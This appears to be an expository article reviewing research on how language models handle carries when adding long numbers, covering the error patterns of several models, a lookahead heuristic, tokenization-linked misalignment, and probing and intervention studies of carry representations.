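About 19% of the columns in random sums are boundary columns, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 of them on average. If p is 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%.

| Digits in each number | Average boundary columns | Correct if p = 0.01 | Correct if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 19 | 83% | 98% |
| 300 | 57 | 56% | 94% |
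| 1,000 | 190 | 15% | 83% |

Someone who tested only ten-digit sums would need hundreds of them to tell these two error rates apart.

### Looking one digit ahead

A model that goes straight to the answer has to write the leftmost digit first, before it has worked out any carries. Baeumel and colleagues propose that some models deal with this by looking only at the next column to the right. If the digits in that column sum to t, the model chooses at random between two possible carries:

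⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋

The first formula is right if the column has no incoming carry, and the second is right if it has one. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, and both formulas give a carry of 1. The model therefore writes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the correct first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. The model writes the correct first digit of 402 half the time and writes 3 the other half.

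This heuristic is itself a rule that agrees with addition on most examples, such as 182 + 376. The tens digits add up to 9 in only a tenth of random three-digit sums, and even then the guess is right half the time.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, because it determines the digit for 18 of the 19 possible digit sums and leaves a guess for the other one. On 5,000 three-digit sums, Gemma-7B got the first digit right 97.1% of the time with no example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. The corresponding figures for Mistral-7B were 94.6% and 97.5%.

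The match is less impressive than it looks because the calculation weights all 19 digit sums equally. A digit sum of 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs. With uniformly random digits, the heuristic would be right 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time, and three of the four results are clearly better than that.

A second experiment shows why. The researchers made five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries, and measured how often the models got the first digit right.

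| Carries in the sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| From the units only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| From the tens only | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| From the units, through tens digits that sum to 9 | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| None, but the tens digits sum to 9 | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

Both models had trouble only when the tens digits summed to 9, as the heuristic predicts, but they did much better than the predicted 50%. A model that ignored the units couldn't tell the last two rows apart, so its scores on them would total about 100% however it guessed. Mistral's total 148% and Gemma's 167%, so both must have used some information about the units. From these scores, we would expect overall accuracy of about 97% for Mistral and 98% for Gemma on random sums. Digit sums of 9 are more common than the calculation assumes, but the models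 also handle them better than it assumes, and the close match with 97.4% seems to come from these two differences cancelling out.

The same two rows rule out the simpler rule "carry when the digit sum is 10 or more", which ignores the incoming carry. A model following that rule would score 0% when a carry passed through the tens and 100% when none did.

Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits in a single token, and it got every first digit right in both difficult sets. But a six-digit answer takes two tokens, so the model has to account for a carry from the second token when it writes the first. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits sum to 9, so a carry from the tens continues into the thousands. Llama-3's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums like this, but not when the hundreds digits alone produced the carry.

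Adding more numbers makes it harder to anticipate the carry. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and 9 of the 37 possible digit sums leave it uncertain. The heuristic's predicted accuracy on the first digit falls to 87.8%, or 85% if we weight the digit sums by how often they occur. With one example in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy was 90.7% and Mistral's was 81.4%.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) asked three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, to write their answers in reverse, units first. All three did worse, and the final version's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9%. Reversing the answer should have helped if looking ahead were the only difficulty. However, the two conditions used different sums. Reversed answers are also presumably rare in training text, so the unfamiliar format could easily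 have outweighed any benefit from the easier order.

The length of a chain of carries also predicted difficulty poorly in Dalton's tests. All three versions scored at least 96.8% on sums where a carry passed through every column, such as 9999 + 1. They did worst, at 66% to 74%, on sums whose digits looked likely to produce a long chain but didn't.

### Errors on sums of up to 100 digits

The experiments with Mistral and Gemma used short sums and small models. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues tested larger commercial models on much longer sums. They generated 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and gave all 10,000 to each model with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They sorted the wrong answers by type.

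One common error was misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

The other common type was a carrying error at a boundary column. To find these, the researchers looked at the leftmost wrong digit. If it was 1 too high and the column to its right totalled 9, the model had apparently carried when it shouldn't have. If it was 1 too low and that column totalled 10, the model had apparently missed a carry.

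| Model | Errors of either type |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were at boundary columns, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits. Even the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code made mistakes when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result.

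Misalignment, which is unrelated to when to carry, seems to depend partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits them into groups of three digits from the left, which can leave one or two digits at the end. It was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read single digits, usually shifted it by one. But models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so leftover digits can't be the only cause.

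### Independent slips at boundary columns

For the carrying errors, Bie and colleagues tested the (1 − p)ⁿ model directly. They selected sums with exactly 15 boundary columns, which are typically about 75 digits long, and chose p for each model to match how often it got these sums wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that a model gets exactly i boundary columns right before its first mistake is

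p(1 − p)ⁱ

The observed counts were often close to what this formula predicts, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The main exception was the last boundary column, where several models made fewer mistakes than predicted. Models were generally more accurate on the rightmost digits, perhaps because they have fewer columns left to anticipate by then.

In the results, unwanted carries at 9 and missed carries at 10 were both much more common than any other combination of wrong digit and column total. A fixed wrong threshold would produce a different pattern of errors. A model that always carried at 9 would never miss a carry at 10, and it would get one of these sums right only if all 15 boundary columns totalled 10, which happens about once in 33,000 sums.

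The prompts contained no demonstrations, so these are errors of execution. Even in a test with demonstrations, errors at boundary columns wouldn't prove that a model had inferred the wrong rule. Few examples settle whether to carry in these columns, but a small miscalculation also matters most there. Mistaking a total of 9 for 10 makes the carry wrong, while mistaking 5 for 6 doesn't affect it. A model with the correct rule and slightly unreliable totals would therefore make its carrying errors in the same places as a model that starts carrying at 9 or 11 instead of 10.

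Splitting the errors in boundary columns by digit sum could narrow down the cause. About 53% of these columns have a digit sum of 9, and the rest have 8 or 10. If a model adds the digits correctly but misjudges the incoming carry, it gets the outgoing carry wrong only when the digit sum is 9. Errors in the other boundary columns would suggest unreliable digit sums or an unclear threshold. Bie and colleagues don't report this breakdown, though their data should allow it.

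### A wrong rule learned from every possible column

In very small networks, carrying errors can come from a wrong rule that fits the training examples. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained such networks from scratch on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which fill all 200 cells of the carry table.

The basic network got 92% of the two-digit sums right. But when Shintani added a zero to the front of each number and answer, so that 49 + 07 = 056 became 049 + 007 = 0056, the network got less than 0.1% right. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44%. The numbers and carries had not changed, so the first obstacle was the position of the digits.

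The next obstacle was an ambiguity in the examples. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and simply shows whether the tens column carried. The training sums therefore fit two rules for that digit:

- add the two hundreds digits and the incoming carry
- write 1 if the tens column carried and 0 if it didn't

For 241 + 320 = 561, the first rule gives the correct hundreds digit, 5, and the second gives 0. The networks had a strong bias toward the second rule. Training them on selected three-digit sums reversed this bias, while the same amount of extra training on familiar sums did not.

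After this repair, the networks still got no more than 4.5% of sums completely right in any of the three-digit tests, because they often got the first part of the answer right but later digits wrong. Further training on complete answers raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%.

So a set of examples that covers every possible column can still leave the rule ambiguous if the learner doesn't treat all columns alike. These networks had only one layer and were trained on no other text, so they are weak evidence about large models, which have been trained on many longer sums.

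### Long sums in late 2026

By late 2026, the strongest models could add much longer numbers when they were allowed to reason first. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand compared ten language models with Sketchpad, the system described earlier, which has a proof of correctness at every length. The 220 problems were 100 sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The table shows Sketchpad and the four highest-scoring language models.

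| System | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 60/60 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 120/120 | 220/220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60/60 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 120/120 | 217/220 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60/60 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 120/120 | 216/220 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60/60 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 120/120 | 207/220 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59/60 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 120/120 | 199/220 |

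GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Nine of Gemini's 13 errors happened because it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, which included its reasoning. Those nine show that its method was too long for the limit, but they don't show that it carried wrongly.

The seven wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and looked like correct ones. Each had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single missed carry could explain one wrong digit, but hundreds of wrong digits suggest that the model skipped a digit or lost its place. Mohsenvand doesn't sort the errors by type, so we don't know how many involved carrying.

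Carrying errors must have been rare. GPT-6.1 Sol's 40 longest sums contained roughly 4,900 boundary columns. Even if all three of its wrong answers began with a carrying error, that would be only one error in about 1,600 boundary columns.

The conditions were too different for these results to measure the rate of progress since February. Bie and colleagues told the models to write only the answer, while Mohsenvand set the leading models to high reasoning. Being able to work through the columns could account for much of the improvement. The samples were also small, with 20 problems at each length and one attempt at each problem. A model that was right 86% of the time would still get all 20 right about once in 20 tries. The difference between 217 and 216 doesn't show which model adds better.

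### Small rules inside the network

A model may give the right carry without calculating it as a person would. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons (the small units whose outputs combine to produce a network's answer) in four models, most closely Llama3-8B. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers.

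One neuron, for example, became active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and made those answers more likely. Other neurons responded to patterns such as both numbers being odd. Many such rules together can make the correct number the most likely answer, though no single rule determines it. For each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such rule.

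To check that the model was using these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy usually fell more on problems where the rule applied than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, because other rules still supported the correct answer.

On average, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the problems it got right, but the combined effect of those neurons favored the correct answer slightly less. The errors came from combining partial information inaccurately, not from a lack of relevant rules or from applying one wrong carry rule.

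However, the study used only numbers that fit into a single token, which for Llama3-8B meant numbers up to 1,000. The model produced the whole answer in one step, so it didn't have to pass a carry from one written digit to the next. A model adding 100-digit numbers has to do that repeatedly and may work differently.

### A carry as a quantity with a threshold

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a model that writes one digit at a time, 10,000 problems, each with three 10-digit numbers to add. They analysed its activations, the internal values it calculates as it processes text. They argue that the model first estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to a whole number.

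They call this quantity the carry potential. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, it is the sum of the parts of the numbers to the right of that column, divided by 100. This is (47 + 55)/100 = 1.02, which barely reaches 1, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 293, the potential is 1.40, which is much further from a whole number.

If the model's estimate contains some random error, the carry will be wrong whenever that error pushes the estimate past a whole number. Let δ be the part of the potential after the decimal point and σ the typical size of the error. Then

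P(wrong carry) = Q(δ / σ) + Q((1 − δ) / σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is more than x standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers carries that come out too low, and the second covers carries that come out too high. The observed errors followed the predicted pattern fairly well, with peaks near whole numbers and few errors halfway between them. The best fit gave a σ of about 0.05.

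With that value, the model would miss the carry in 147 + 255 about 34% of the time and almost never miss it in 147 + 293. These percentages are only illustrative because the value comes from a harder task. This account differs from the lookahead heuristic in its prediction for 149 + 259. The tens digits again sum to 9, so a model using the heuristic would guess at random. But this account predicts an error rate of only about 5%, because the carry potential is 1.08.

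Wen and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. They recalculated each digit from the probes' estimates of the digit sum and the carry potential, and replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with those estimates. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, the share was 96.0% when they supplied the true carry and estimated only the digit sum, but 90.5% when they supplied the true digit sum and estimated only the carry. The model's information about the carry was evidently less reliable than its information about the digits in the column.

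Finally, the researchers tried to change the answer by editing the model's activations. They averaged the activations from cases where the model correctly wrote 4 with an incoming carry of 1, and separately from cases where it correctly wrote 5 with an incoming carry of 2. Moving other activations in the direction from the first average to the second could change the answer from 4 to 5, and a smaller push was enough when the model was close to the threshold. But the two averages differ in the digit written as well as in the carry, so the push may have made the model more likely to write 5 without changing a separate carry that it used to calculate the digit.

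### Reading a carry and controlling it

In November 2026, Dalton applied a stricter test to Olmo-3. Probes could read the incoming and outgoing carries from the model's activations, with similar accuracy in an early version and the final one. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To show that the model relies on the carry, a researcher should be able to change it and see the answer change correctly.

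Dalton used pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change that column's answer digit but not its outgoing carry or any other digit. An intervention that also changed the rest of the answer didn't count as a success.

None of the three methods worked reliably. Pushing the activations in the direction found by the probes failed to control the carry. A second method learned which part of the activations to swap between the two sums, but produced the expected answer in only 1.6% of 64 pairs for the early version and 12.5% for the final one. Copying activations directly from one sum to the other, just before the model worked out the column, failed in all 64 attempts.

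The model might store the carry in several places at once or in a form that these methods can't isolate. The interventions may also have targeted the wrong places, and Dalton says the results don't rule out a way to control carries. But the results do mean that reading a correct carry from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model is following the column method.

Carries that the model writes down are easier to test. Dalton let the final version of Olmo-3 work through sums in words, then stopped it from looking back at certain statements. Hiding the statement that used a carry caused little more disruption than hiding a random one. Also hiding the preceding statement, where the model had worked out the carry, caused significantly more disruption than hiding two random statements. This suggests that the model relied on its written carries but could often recover a hidden carry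 from the preceding statement. Hiding both statements also affected other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the loss of the carry can't explain all the disruption.
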